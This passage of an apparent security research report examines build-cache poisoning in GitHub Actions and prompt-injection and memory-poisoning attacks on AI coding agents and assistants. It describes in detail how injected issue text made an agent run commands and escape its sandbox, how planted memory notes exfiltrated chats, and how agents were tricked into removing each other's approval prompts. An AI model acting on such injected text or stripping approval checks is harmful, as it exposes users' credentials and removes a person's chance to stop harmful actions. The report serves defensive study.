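In the same-day post-mortem, Linsley still wanted to confirm in the logs that the measuring job had called the caching step, and did not yet know whether the attacker had poisoned a second set of entries. The missing log confirmation is a small gap in the proof, because an entry with the right label appeared in the right scope 18 minutes after the malicious code started, and both release runs that loaded it published malware. heise's *After cyberattacks* (2026) reports that TanStack later said it had acted too carelessly and was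 considering limits on pull requests.

### What happened to those who installed the packages

The malicious packages searched each computer for credentials, including those for cloud services, GitHub and npm. If the victim maintained npm packages, the malware tried to publish infected versions of those too. In its security advisory, listed in the public OSV database as *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), TanStack told users to treat any computer that had installed an affected version as compromised and to replace every credential accessible from it.

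According to Kurmi, the worm soon reached packages from the automation company UiPath, the AI company Mistral and others. A commenter in the GitHub thread said that day that more than 200 packages outside TanStack were infected. The npm registry was in effect a much larger shared store, where one project's release run wrote a package and thousands of other projects' runs could read it. The worm also planted itself in the settings of VS Code and of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so it could survive a restart. Nobody has published a reliable count of the people affected, and TanStack did not know how often users had downloaded the packages.

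The most detailed account from a victim is *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) by Grafana Labs, a company that makes monitoring software. According to the review, the malicious code ran on Grafana's build servers at 19:21 UTC, about a minute after the first packages appeared, which was too soon for anyone to have prevented it. Grafana replaced the credentials it believed the malware had taken but missed one.

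On 14 May an attacker used that credential to make a malicious change in one of Grafana's repositories, and later that day began copying all of the company's code. A ransom demand followed, and Grafana's security team heard of it on the morning of 16 May, more than four days after the malware had run. The company refused to pay, citing the FBI's guidance.

Much of Grafana's code is public, but the attacker also obtained private code, internal operational information, and the names and email addresses of business contacts. Grafana found no unauthorised access to its customers' production systems. It also says in its summary that nobody altered its code, which is hard to reconcile with its own timeline, in which staff identified and undid the attacker's changes on 17 May. Mandiant, the security firm Grafana hired to check the investigation, reported more narrowly that it found no evidence of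 tampering in Grafana's public organisations or in the production repositories from which users receive software.

The clean-up was expensive even without a ransom. Grafana stopped all non-critical code changes on 18 May and began lifting the freeze on 26 May, one reviewed repository at a time. Its engineers scanned 1,200 repositories, audited 280 applications connected to GitHub and carried out 1,500 security reviews of pull requests. They did another 2,300 reviews in a single critical repository to look for unauthorised changes. The company has not given a cost for this work.

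Cline and Grafana both replaced their credentials promptly once they knew of the danger, but each missed one. Emptying a poisoned cache is quick. It is much harder to list everything the run that loaded it could have reached, and a single omission is enough for an attacker.

### Why nobody knows how common these attacks are

TanStack's case proves that an outsider with no rights in a project can get malware into its official releases through the cache, and Grafana's review gives an idea of the harm this can do to a single company. Neither shows how often such attacks happen. Both known attackers drew attention to themselves by publishing packages on a public registry, where security firms look for suspicious releases. An attacker who poisoned a cache only to copy a secret might never have been discovered.

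The attacks also left poor traces. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* points out that GitHub's audit log, where an owner would look first, did not record the cache write in the TanStack attack. Cline's failed nightly builds were visible to anyone for about a week, but they were publicly connected with cache poisoning by Khan, who had been checking Cline's runs because of the unanswered report. The attacker's issue survived only in an outside archive. If no one had been checking its runs, a project with the same weakness could easily have mistaken a few failed builds for an ordinary fault.

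## Weaknesses researchers demonstrated in real build pipelines

Two years before the attack on TanStack, Khan publicly showed that a build cache could carry a stranger's code into a release. Khan and other researchers have since found the same weakness in projects including some run by Google and OpenAI. They reported it to the owners, and no attacker is known to have used it in those projects.

### Khan's research in 2024

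*The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, which Khan published in May 2024, explains why running outsiders' code on the default branch is unsafe even when the job has a read-only token and no secrets. Khan had been building a scanner for workflows that run such code, and it flagged some of these jobs. Like most developers at the time, Khan initially thought they were safe and counted them as false alarms.

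The attack worked because a job with a read-only token could still save cache files for a more privileged workflow, a gap that TanStack's attacker later used. GitHub's caching step also unpacked everything in a saved copy, including files from outside the folder chosen for caching. Khan thought GitHub could have prevented the attack by restoring only the expected files.

If an attacker compromised a component that a locked-down job used, the component could poison the cache just as an outsider's pull request could.

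Khan named five affected projects. In each of them, a run with almost no rights could reach one with valuable credentials:

- In Angular, Google's framework for building websites, the credentials were the keys for deploying the documentation sites.
- In MDN, a widely used reference for web developers, an attacker could have altered the published site.
- In Hyperledger Besu, a program for taking part in the Ethereum network, an attacker could have published altered copies of the program and stolen users' private keys.
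- In Temporian, a Google library, the second workflow had a token that could write to the repository.
- In a component from the security company Chainguard, the release workflow had access to the key that signs releases.

Khan described the test on Angular, which had a workflow that ran outsiders' pull requests through an external testing service. The workflow started on the default branch without anyone's approval, but its token was read-only and the only secret it could access was the credential for the testing service. Khan thought Google had probably accepted this risk because so little was at stake.

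Khan reported the weakness on 5 March 2024. Google could not reproduce the attack in a fork and gave Khan permission to try it on the real repository. On 9 March, Khan used the testing run's access to place altered files in the cache, and a scheduled run loaded them and executed Khan's code. But Khan had prepared the files a few days earlier, and they no longer matched the project's list of components, so all of Angular's automated builds broke. Khan told Google which cache entries to delete and stopped testing. Google paid a reward of $1,000, which was low because only the documentation sites were at risk.

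### GitHub's response then and later

Khan also reported to GitHub that a job's cache credential kept working for six hours, even after the job had finished. GitHub confirmed the findings but said they "do not present a significant security risk" and paid no reward. It reasoned that an attacker would first have to take over a job, and could then misuse the credential anyway. Khan agreed that the attack did not technically cross a security boundary. In practice, though, the extra hours meant an attacker did not have to break in repeatedly or keep a job running for suspiciously long, so maintainers were less likely to notice.

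GitHub treated all runs on the default branch as equally trusted, so it saw nothing wrong with one run changing what another would load. But maintainers had begun to give some runs on that branch fewer permissions, assuming that this contained them. GitHub's position was consistent, but it left those maintainers with a false sense of security.

GitHub later moved towards Khan's view. Around the end of 2024, it stopped jobs from writing to the cache after they finished and added clearer warnings to its documentation. GitHub's code scanner now reports cache poisoning as an error with a severity of 7.5, and its help page advises against caching in release workflows. GitHub (2026) wrote in July that the read-only rule it introduced in June closes a common path from a minor vulnerability to release credentials.

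On 20 November 2025, GitHub began enforcing a new policy for deleting cache entries, which according to Khan made cache poisoning easier than ever.

### A signed program that did not match its source

Khan's 2024 article also showed how malicious packages could carry valid provenance, as TanStack's later did. Khan wrote a small demonstration program whose source code prints a greeting, and published two releases from the same version of the source. Both had signed provenance, but the released program printed something else because the build had loaded a poisoned cache. Users would have had to take the finished program apart to discover this, because the source code, the workflow and the signed record showed no sign of it.

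The third level of SLSA, a set of public standards for secure software builds, requires that one build cannot insert false entries into a cache that another build uses. Khan concluded that no release build using GitHub's cache could meet that level. That conclusion applied to the cache as it worked in 2024, before the restriction on cache writes.

Khan also imagined an investigation of a careful attack. The source code would be clean, the build server would be gone, and the logs would look normal. The poisoned entry might have expired, and the pull request might have vanished along with the attacker's account. TanStack's maintainers, by contrast, found the poisoned entry the same day.

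### From a test workflow to Angular's main repository

On 10 December 2025, Angular's developers added a small workflow to a repository that holds their internal tools. It only printed details about the repository, to test how GitHub reported them. Khan reports in *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* that a stranger could run their own code in the workflow by opening a pull request. On its own, this achieved nothing, because the workflow had a read-only token and used no secrets.

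A scheduled job in the same repository kept Angular's components up to date. The job loaded files from the default branch's cache and held an access token for `angular-robot`, the account the team uses for automated pull requests. Khan used the test run to poison the cache. The next day the scheduled job loaded the altered files, and Khan received the `angular-robot` token.

Khan demonstrated everything up to this point on Google's real repository. The token was less useful than it first appeared, because the robot could change labels in Angular's main repository but not code. The remaining steps would have required harmful changes to the main branch, so Khan did not carry them out and instead argued that they would work, using evidence from Angular's public automation files.

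The argument depended on an exception in Angular's review process. If someone changed a pull request after a maintainer had approved it, Angular normally cancelled the approval, but it did not do so for pull requests from certain bot accounts. An attacker with the bot's token could wait for an approval and then alter the pull request. If a maintainer accepted the altered version, a later run in the main repository would expose a key with administrative rights, which the attacker could use to change Angular's code directly.

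This second half is plausible but less certain than the first. It needed a suitable pull request at the right time, and a maintainer who would accept the change without noticing it. Khan acknowledged that people review the robot's pull requests, but argued that they trust those requests more than a stranger's.

Google accepted the argument, classified the report as a supply chain compromise of one of its most important open-source projects, and paid $31,337. Khan had reported the problem on 11 December. Google disabled the test workflow the next day and marked the problem as fixed on 21 December. Khan published the account on 3 March 2026.

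Disabling the workflow removed the stranger's way in. Khan's timeline mentions no change to the scheduled job's use of the cache or to the exception for bots. If neither changed, another insecure workflow in that repository could have allowed the same attack, at least until GitHub restricted cache writes in June.

### OpenAI's Codex repository

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and developers download its official npm package millions of times a month. OpenAI used Codex to label incoming issues in the project's repository. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) describe how they used this workflow to reach the package's publication process. Worty and Madder are the online names of Pierre Martin and Garance de la Brosse of the security company Depi.

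The entry point resembled Cline's. The workflow placed the text of each new issue in the agent's instructions, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it. *Issue Labeler*, a copy of the workflow file on another site, gives the run read-only access to the repository, but this would not have protected the cache, for the same reason as at TanStack. OpenAI's guidance for running Codex in workflows, *Codex GitHub Action*, recommends limiting who can start such a run and cleaning issue text before it reaches the agent. The labelling workflow did not follow the first recommendation.

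Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, an article on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, reports that Depi's test text made the agent run commands. Depi also escaped the sandbox that restricts the agent, though it did so in its own test environment with a more permissive setting than OpenAI's public configuration used. The escape gave Depi the job's credentials, including one for the cache.

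Next, a build job with more permissions would load the poisoned cache and run an altered file during its tests. The attacker would then create a fake release of Codex. When a maintainer deleted the release, another workflow would start. npm would accept that workflow's identity for publishing the package because OpenAI, like TanStack, used trusted publishing.

Worty and Madder write that the vulnerability "allowed us to gain control over the publishing pipeline" and stress that it was the real package, not a test. Antipov's account supports a narrower claim. Depi demonstrated the commands and the theft of credentials in its own environment, but did not publish a malicious version of Codex. Because that environment differed from OpenAI's original configuration, the demonstration does not fully prove that the whole path would have worked against OpenAI. There is no sign that anyone tampered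 with the official package.

Depi reported the weakness through Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for companies. OpenAI replaced the agent with a plain call to a language model that cannot run commands. A stranger's issue can still make the model choose the wrong label, but the model cannot write to a cache. OpenAI paid an initial reward of $1,000 and had not finished its assessment by mid-November.

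It is unclear whether all this happened before or after GitHub's cache change of 26 June 2026. Depi published its account on 11 November, and Antipov gives no date for the discovery, the report or the fix. Worty and Madder say they had joined forces six months earlier and that this was their first operation together, which suggests they began no earlier than about May, a few weeks before the change.

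Whether Depi found the path before or after GitHub's change matters because the change normally stops a run started by a new issue from writing to the default branch's cache. OpenAI's releases may have been exposed in the way Depi describes if Depi found the path in May or June. If the discovery came later, GitHub's restriction should have stopped the attack at the cache, unless something in OpenAI's configuration allowed the write. Antipov says only that the poisoning now depends on the particular workflow's permissions.

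### How far each test went

| Case | Untrusted run | Shared store | Privileged run | How far the test went | Owner's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angular, main repository, March 2024 | Job testing outsiders' pull requests | Default branch's build cache | Scheduled job in the same repository; other jobs held the keys for the documentation sites | On the real repository, a scheduled run executed Khan's code | Google allowed the test and paid $1,000 |
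| MDN, Besu, Temporian and Chainguard, 2024 | Jobs running outsiders' code | Default branch's build cache | Jobs with publishing, signing or write credentials | Khan lists the possible harm but not the tests | MDN paid $3,000 and Besu $2,000; MDN, Temporian and Chainguard changed their code |
| Angular, internal tools, December 2025 | Test workflow that a pull request could start | Default branch's build cache | Scheduled job that updates components | On the real repository, Khan obtained the robot's token; the path to the main repository was an argument | Google disabled the workflow within a day or so and paid $31,337 |
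| Codex, published November 2026 | AI agent labelling new issues | Build cache | Build job, then the workflow that npm trusts | In its own environment, Depi ran commands and took credentials; it released no malicious version | OpenAI replaced the agent with a model that cannot run commands; first reward $1,000 |

The two Angular tests are the strongest evidence here. Khan controlled the run that wrote to the cache and saw the result in the run that read it, so the link between the two runs is not in doubt. The investigation of the Cline attack is weaker evidence of such a link because it had no record of the triage run writing to the cache. The Angular tests are weaker evidence of what would have happened next, since both stopped well short of a malicious release.

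### Tests on copies and on live projects

Tests on a copy of a repository can overstate or understate the risk to the original. Depi's more permissive sandbox setting may have made the Codex attack look easier than it was. In Google's 2024 case, the attack failed in a fork but worked on the real repository the next day. A fork has its own cache and may lack the secrets and scheduled runs that make the original vulnerable.

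Tests on live projects avoid this problem but can do damage. Khan's first test broke Angular's builds, and Khan warns that a researcher could accidentally poison a release. A poisoned entry in frequent use might stay in place for months if nobody notices it. Publicly visible tests can also give attackers ideas, as Bargury thinks Khan's tests on the copy of Cline's repository did.

Rewards encourage researchers to show how much damage a weakness could cause. Khan believes that a report showing only that the Angular test workflow could run a stranger's code would have earned nothing, and advises others to keep escalating until they can prove the greatest possible impact. Escalation has been useful because owners tend to dismiss a weakness in a job without secrets. But rewards also encourage researchers to describe the worst outcome they can defend, and the last steps of such a description are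 usually the least tested.

Depi also has a commercial interest, since it sells the scanning platform that flagged the Codex repository. In its article, Depi says customers first took the finding for a false positive. OpenAI removed the agent's ability to run commands, which suggests that the entry point was real but does not confirm the later steps. A cautious owner would make the same change after learning that strangers could steer the agent.

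### How many projects were exposed

Successful disclosures are poor evidence of how common the weakness is. Khan and Depi both used scanners to find suspicious workflows, then pursued the promising results. Khan does not report how many repositories the scanner examined or how many attempts failed. Prominent projects also attract more attention because they pay rewards and make better headlines.

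*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) comes closest to counting these weaknesses. It examined 13,392 workflows that use AI, in 10,792 repositories, for paths by which an outsider's text could influence the model and then the rest of the job. It found 881 workflows with such a path, of which 362 had an effective safeguard, such as a limit on who could start the run. Of the remaining 519, it confirmed 496 as exploitable under its assumptions about the attacker. These were in 440 repositories, about 4 percent of those examined.

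This does not mean that 4 percent of these projects had a path through a shared cache to a privileged run. In 391 of the 496 cases, the attacker could influence an operation such as labelling an issue or posting a comment, which does not by itself let anyone write to a cache. Many projects may also have had no privileged job that loaded the same cache. However, the survey covered only workflows that use AI, so it would have missed TanStack's measuring job and both Angular workflows, which ran a stranger's code without involving a model.

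Kaspersky's *Potential Threat* gives a much larger figure, about 250,000 potential security issues in publicly accessible GitHub Actions. Kaspersky, which sells security products, counted issues rather than projects, so a single repository could contribute many. The figure suggests that careless configuration is widespread, but readers can't tell from it how many releases are exposed.

Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested more systematically in *GitInject*, running eleven attack scenarios against five workflows from four AI providers. They ran the workflows on GitHub itself, in temporary repositories. Researchers can repeat such tests without endangering a live project, and GitHub enforces its own permissions and sandbox limits, which a simulation might get wrong. The scenarios covered planted configuration files, stolen credentials, manipulated judgements and disrupted service,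 but not shared caches.

For each project, a survey of cache exposure would have to identify the runs on the default branch that outsiders can influence, then check whether any run with valuable credentials loads the same cache. Much of this information is in public workflow files, so researchers could probably automate the search. They would still have to test a sample, because the files leave out some important details, such as what the robot's token could do in Angular's main repository. The results would also depend on the survey's date, since GitHub's June change should have closed many of these paths even in projects that didn't change their own files.

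## Reports on assistant memory, shared workspaces and artifacts in use

In the build-cache attacks, a run with few permissions wrote a file that a run with valuable credentials later executed. Most reported attacks on assistants' memory are milder because they persist without reaching a more privileged run. An attacker gets a note into one user's memory, and the note influences that user's later chats, which have the same permissions as the first. Reports on shared workspaces include a few cases where the attack did gain privileges, but in some of them an outsider or malware wrote the shared content, rather than one of the owner's own runs.

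### False memories in ChatGPT

Soon after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that lasts between chats, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that web pages could add to it. He reported this in May 2024, but OpenAI closed the report because it regarded false memories as a problem of model safety rather than security.

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a demonstration that Rehberger sent the next month, which was harder to dismiss. In one chat, ChatGPT read an untrusted page and wrote instructions to the user's memory. Every later chat loaded those instructions, and the Mac app sent everything the user typed and ChatGPT's replies to the attacker's server.

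In September 2024, OpenAI released a fix that blocked the route by which the data left. Rehberger had first reported that route in April 2023, and OpenAI had until then closed it only in the web version. A web page or document could still write to memory. In OpenAI's later terms, the fix removed a sink but left the source, so an attacker could have used planted notes to exploit the next dangerous capability that ChatGPT acquired.

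The security firm Tenable later found another way to change ChatGPT's memories. According to its advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, an attacker could leave instructions in the comments on a popular website. If a user asked ChatGPT to summarise the page, its search component could pass the instructions on, and ChatGPT would change the user's memories. Tenable contacted OpenAI in December 2024, and the advisory lists no fix. OpenAI has since replaced the models involved, so neither finding is good evidence about ChatGPT today.

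The later chats in these cases belonged to the same user and had the same tools as the first. The attacker gained access to future conversations but no additional permissions.

### A travel assistant with a poisoned summary

*When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines a memory that the agent fills automatically. The team built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for running AI agents. The assistant could read websites and book, look up or cancel trips. At the end of each session, a language model wrote a summary, which the service added to the assistant's instructions for that user's next session. Developers can set the service to keep these summaries for up to a year.

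In the test, the user asked the assistant to read an attacker's web page. The reply looked normal, but the summary of the session contained the attacker's instructions. When the user came back several days later to book another trip, the assistant booked it and also sent the booking details to the attacker.

No run gained permissions, because the later session had the same user and tools, and each user had a separate memory. But the attacker's text gained authority, because it entered the first session as web page content and the second as part of the assistant's own instructions, which models follow more readily. Under the minimum rule, the summary would have kept the web page's low level of trust.

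Amazon told Unit 42 that developers can easily prevent such attacks by turning on Bedrock's filter for prompt attacks. Unit 42 had left the filter off, and it accepts that the filter can stop this attack but reports no test with it on. Its owner, Palo Alto Networks, also sells protection of its own. The demonstration shows that the attack can work on an assistant with minimal protection, but not how often it works, which the laboratory experiments on memory address.

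### Companies that advertise through memory

The best evidence that people outside laboratories try to poison assistants' memory comes from advertising. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes a 60-day review of links to AI assistants in email traffic. Security researchers found 50 distinct requests meant to plant a favourable note about a company, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services.

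Many of the links were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled request to summarise the page and save a lasting note in the company's favour. Ready-made software for adding such buttons to a website is publicly available, which probably explains why so many companies used similar wording. All of them were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products.

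These 50 requests were attempts, and Microsoft did not measure how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the note, or whether the note changed the advice anyone received. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. Success varied between assistants and over time, and several behaviours previously reported in Microsoft's Copilot no longer occurred. The researchers suggest the technique is already widespread, but they don't say how many links they reviewed, so readers can't calculate a rate.

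The session that would store the note and the sessions that would read it belong to the same user, so privilege did not rise here either. The note can still do harm, because the user may later ask about something much more important than the subject of the page that planted it. Microsoft also suggests that misplaced trust could spread, since an assistant that remembers a site as reliable may also believe strangers' comments there. That is plausible, but the researchers did not test it.

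### From one project to all of them

Researchers at Cisco found a weakness in Claude Code that let one project affect a user's other projects. Claude Code keeps notes on each project in files on the user's computer. In the test, the user asked it to set up an unfamiliar project, and it offered to install the components the project needed. Once the user agreed, code in the installation rewrote the notes for all of the user's projects and changed settings that applied to every session.

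Later sessions in any project loaded the altered notes. When the researchers asked a poisoned session where to keep a secret key, it recommended putting the key in the project's source files and gave no warning.

Whether the installed code gained privilege depends on where the owner draws the boundary. A developer may try out a stranger's project in one session and work on the company's main product in the next. If the developer trusts those projects to different degrees, the altered notes crossed from one trust level to another. But both sessions ran under the same user account, and the installed code already had all of that account's rights, so it could have stolen a key without involving the agent.

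Anthropic took the second view, telling Cisco that it treats the user's account as fully trusted and that users are responsible for vetting what they install. It still changed Claude Code so that the notes are no longer part of the system prompt, the base instructions that shape the model's behaviour. GitHub had reasoned similarly about the build cache in 2024.

Some accounts of this weakness claim more than the test showed. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with the Cisco researcher Idan Habler, opens by claiming that a single poisoned memory can spread across sessions, users and subagents (helpers that a main agent starts). Cisco's own write-up demonstrates spread across one user's sessions and projects, and mentions spread to teammates only as a possible consequence. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*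 treats the finding as a clear example of a recognised type of risk, but one of the researchers behind it wrote that article, so it is not independent confirmation.

### A stranger's instruction file in a privileged review

In February 2026 an outside GitHub account called hackerbot-claw tried to exploit a project's instruction file. The account described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, traces its attacks on at least seven public repositories over about ten days.

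One of them, `ambient-code/platform`, used Claude Code to review pull requests. Hackerbot-claw opened a pull request that replaced the project's instruction file with its own. The review workflow used the `pull_request_target` event, fetched the outsider's version of the files and prompted Claude to read the instruction file first. Text from an account with no rights in the project therefore entered a run whose token could change the repository's contents, which was a privilege escalation. The outsider supplied the file directly, so the text did not pass through an earlier run of the project's own.

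The attack failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the planted instructions, refused to follow them and warned the maintainers, and it did the same with a second, subtler version. The workflow also limited the agent to viewing and commenting, so even a model that followed the instructions could not have edited the project's files. But it could have posted the false approval the attacker wanted, and a maintainer might have believed it.

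Two refusals by one model are too few to show how reliable that protection is. The maintainers had also gone against Anthropic's guidance by letting any GitHub user start a review that used such a powerful token. If a maintainer had accepted the pull request, the planted file would have become part of the project, and later Claude Code sessions there would have loaded it.

### A worm in the startup files

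In June 2026 a worm called Miasma added harmful startup files to many projects. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) describes files for Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, and the code editors Cursor and VS Code. When a developer opened an affected project in one of these tools, the files could start malware that searched for credentials to cloud services, GitHub and npm.

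Most of the files made the tool run the malware automatically, regardless of the model's judgment. The file for Cursor instead contained text telling its agent to run the malware, which a cautious model could in principle have refused to do.

SafeDep found that the worm had altered five repositories belonging to one developer within 49 seconds. SafeDep also searched GitHub and found 123 repositories with the same startup files. The true number was probably higher because the search covers only default branches. The number of developers who opened an infected project is unknown.

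The later sessions often had broad privileges, since developers' computers hold keys to many systems. But the evidence suggests that malware using stolen access tokens wrote the startup files, not an untrusted agent run. The tokens already let the attacker change the projects, and the startup files gave the attacker a way to reach everything else on the developers' computers. The attack is strong evidence that startup files can carry malware into privileged sessions, but weak evidence that a compromised agent would plant them. SafeDep could not confirm how the attacker first gained access.

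Tenable describes another way the worm spread within a single computer. The worm searched the developer's home folder for agents' settings files, and a change to those files can affect sessions in projects the worm never touched.

Microsoft's part in the episode is less clear. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reported that the company had shut down more than 70 of its repositories while it investigated a breach. ComplexDiscovery's *When the Worm Targets the Assistant* cautions that public evidence does not establish that Microsoft's repositories carried the files aimed at AI agents. That seems too cautious for `Azure/durabletask`, which SafeDep lists among the repositories with those files. Microsoft may have shut down most of the others as a precaution.

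### Agents that loosen each other's restrictions

Many developers run several coding agents on one computer, and each agent keeps its settings in ordinary files. Willison (2025) reports in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that Rehberger discovered that an attacker could trick such agents into editing each other's settings.

Rehberger had shown that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, could change its own settings so that it no longer asked the user before acting. Developers of several agents responded by preventing an agent from changing its own settings, but a different agent could still change them. A run that had read a stranger's text could therefore write to a second agent's settings, and that agent's next run would start with fewer restrictions than its owner had chosen.

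This is the clearest demonstration so far of an untrusted agent run producing a more privileged one through a shared workspace. Both agents normally run under the same user account, so the added privilege is the freedom to act without asking for approval. This matters because the approval request is often a person's last chance to stop a harmful command.

Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, tried the same idea about six months later, before learning of Rehberger's work, and found that it still worked even as agents got better at protecting themselves. The problem is hard for any one company to solve. A vendor can stop its agent from changing its own settings, but to protect other agents' settings, it would have to know where every other product keeps its files or stop its agent from writing outside the current project.

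### Files passed between workflows

Artifacts often pass from a less privileged workflow to a more privileged one by design, as in the chained workflows that OWASP warns about. Splitting the work this way protects the project only if the more privileged workflow treats the earlier one's results as untrusted data. It should not execute them, and it should check even a short value, such as a number or a name, before using it.

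One of hackerbot-claw's attacks came close to this route. In the `microsoft/ai-discovery-agent` repository, a workflow saved details of the attacker's pull request to a file, and the attacker's code apparently ran while it did so. Sharma infers this from a step that should have taken milliseconds but took more than two and a half minutes. A later workflow, which applies formatting changes, read the saved details and failed because one of the values was wrong.

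An outsider therefore influenced a later workflow through a saved file, although the only visible effect was a breakdown. Sharma does not compare the two workflows' permissions, so it is unclear whether the later one had more privileges. The attacker may not have intended to affect the later workflow, since the code had already run in the earlier one.

### What a person can check before a run uses it

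Instruction files in a repository are the easiest of these stores to inspect because version control records each change. A project can also require a maintainer to approve changes to particular files, and Tenable recommends mandatory review for agents' configuration files. The Miasma commits would have looked odd to anyone who read them, since one was labeled as an update to the project's components but changed none of them.

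But nobody had to approve those commits, because the attacker wrote directly to the projects with stolen tokens. In Microsoft's case, the attacker also backdated a commit to 2020 and put it in a dormant branch. According to SafeDep, most projects that review changes ignore the folders that hold these files. Review also comes too late if an agent loads an outsider's version of the files before anyone has accepted it, as happened at `ambient-code/platform`. Settings in a developer's home folder are usually outside any project's version control.

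Memory is harder to supervise because an agent can add notes to it without anyone proposing or approving the change. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* distinguishes these notes, which Claude writes for itself, from instruction files, which people write. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) points out that agents usually update memory separately from their exchanges with the user, so the usual practice of asking a person to approve an action is poorly suited to memory updates. In the travel assistant, the service created the summary after the conversation ended and automatically loaded it into the next one.

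Users of ChatGPT and Copilot can view their saved memories and delete suspicious ones. This helps after an attack if the user thinks to look and can recognise the false entry.

People can usually download an artifact and examine it, but a later workflow may use the file within minutes, before anyone has a reason to look. A finished program is also much harder to read than a changed line in an instruction file. In practice, the workflow that receives an artifact therefore needs to check it automatically.

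There is the least public evidence about memory shared between agents with different permissions, as when a company lets an agent that answers customers' emails and an agent that issues refunds use the same memory. None of these reports traces an attack through such shared memory in a live product. The lack of reports is weak evidence that these attacks don't happen, because an assistant's memory is private, whereas investigators of the Cline and TanStack attacks could use public build records and packages. A user who deletes a strange note from an assistant's memory may also be deleting the only evidence of an attack.

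## Experiments on poisoning agent memory

In a laboratory, researchers can inspect every note an agent saves and repeat the same attack hundreds of times. This lets them measure how often a poisoned memory changes an agent's later behaviour, which reports on live products mostly do not establish. Published success rates range from almost zero to more than 90 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in what the attacker can reach and what the researchers count as a success.

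### Three stages and one rate

A poisoned memory does harm only if a run that has read the attacker's text writes the harmful content to memory, a later run retrieves it, and the agent then acts on it. An experiment can measure each of these stages, and the rate for the whole attack is their product:

end-to-end rate = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if written and retrieved)

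The retrieval rate in this formula covers only attempts in which harmful content reached the memory, and the action rate covers only those in which the later run retrieved that content.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reports how often false memories were saved, retrieved and used for several models. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Pro read documents containing text meant to make it save a false memory, and the user later asked about a related topic. Gemini saved the false memory in 92.0 percent of attempts. Of those memories, 96.7 percent were retrieved in the later conversation, and Gemini used 83.1 percent of the retrieved ones in its answers. Multiplying the three rates gives 73.9 percent, so about 74 in 100 attacks succeeded from start to finish.

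The success rate at a single stage can be very misleading. When the false memory was meant to make an agent take a harmful action, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it to memory in only 3 of 100 attempts, then retrieved and acted on all three. Its retrieval and action rates were therefore both 100 percent, but the end-to-end rate was 3 percent.

Some papers count failed writes as failures of retrieval too. Multiplying their retrieval rate by their writing rate would count the same failures twice.

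### The first attacks on agent memory

*AgentPoison* (2024) showed that an attacker could poison an agent's memory or knowledge base with examples that the agent would retrieve when a request contained a chosen trigger phrase. The attack worked on three kinds of agent and required no retraining of the model. However, *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attack assumes direct write access to the database. An attacker with that access does not need an untrusted run to plant the poison, so the experiment tests whether agents retrieve and act on poisoned memory, but not whether an untrusted run can write it.

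MINJA, a 2025 study, dropped this assumption. Its attacker only talks to the agent, as any user might, and relies on the agent to save harmful records of the conversation. The attack can affect other users only if they share the same memory. The attacker must also write separate text for each question whose answer they want to change.

Wang and colleagues retested both attacks after adapting *AgentPoison* to work through conversation. When the memory stored everything word for word, *AgentPoison* succeeded in 43 to 72 percent of tests, depending on the agent's subject, and MINJA in 6 to 45 percent. The researchers then switched to Mem0, a memory system that extracts facts from a conversation and rewrites them before saving. Success rates fell to 0–2 percent for *AgentPoison* and 3–14 percent for MINJA. Mem0 often discarded the trigger phrase, reworded it, or saved it separately from the harmful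 claim.

### Poison that stays for many runs

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) studied DataInterpreter, a data analysis agent from the MetaGPT project that learns by imitating its own past successes, running on GPT-4o. The agent reads an attacker's document, such as the introductory file of a software project, and runs the code in it. That code creates a memory store containing both invented and genuine successes. Later runs on similar tasks retrieve the invented records and copy the unsafe practices in them, such as skipping checks on data.

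A small number of poisoned records made up a large share of what the agent retrieved for ordinary tasks. But the attack works only on an agent that executes code from documents and doesn't record where its memories came from. An attacker whose code already runs on the agent's computer may have quicker ways to do harm. Poisoning the memory lets the attack carry over to later sessions and reach other users, because they all share the same lasting store.

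In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested web agents that could search, read pages and run commands, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. One type of agent kept only its most recent history, so ordinary injected text eventually dropped out. The researchers' injected text was still there after 20 unrelated tasks because the agent copied it back into its history on each run.

The other version kept a database of 3,000 entries and retrieved those that best matched each new task. After the attack, about 23 of the 50 entries retrieved for an unrelated task were malicious. This result depends heavily on repetition. The researchers first gave the agent 300 rounds of tasks designed to send it to the attacker's page, which left about 240 copies of the harmful text in the database. Few real agents would visit the same hostile page hundreds of times. *Zombie Agents* also describes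 a single visit compromising a medical assistant and a shopping assistant, but the 300-round experiment is not evidence that one visit is enough.

The attack succeeded much less often when the agent saved a summary of its history instead of the history itself. It succeeded in about 77 percent of later tasks when the agent saved its history unchanged, about 12 percent when it saved its reflections, and 3 to 15 percent when it saved refined lessons. Three defences that changed only the agent's instructions helped much less, each leaving the success rate above 60 percent.

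### False memories about the user

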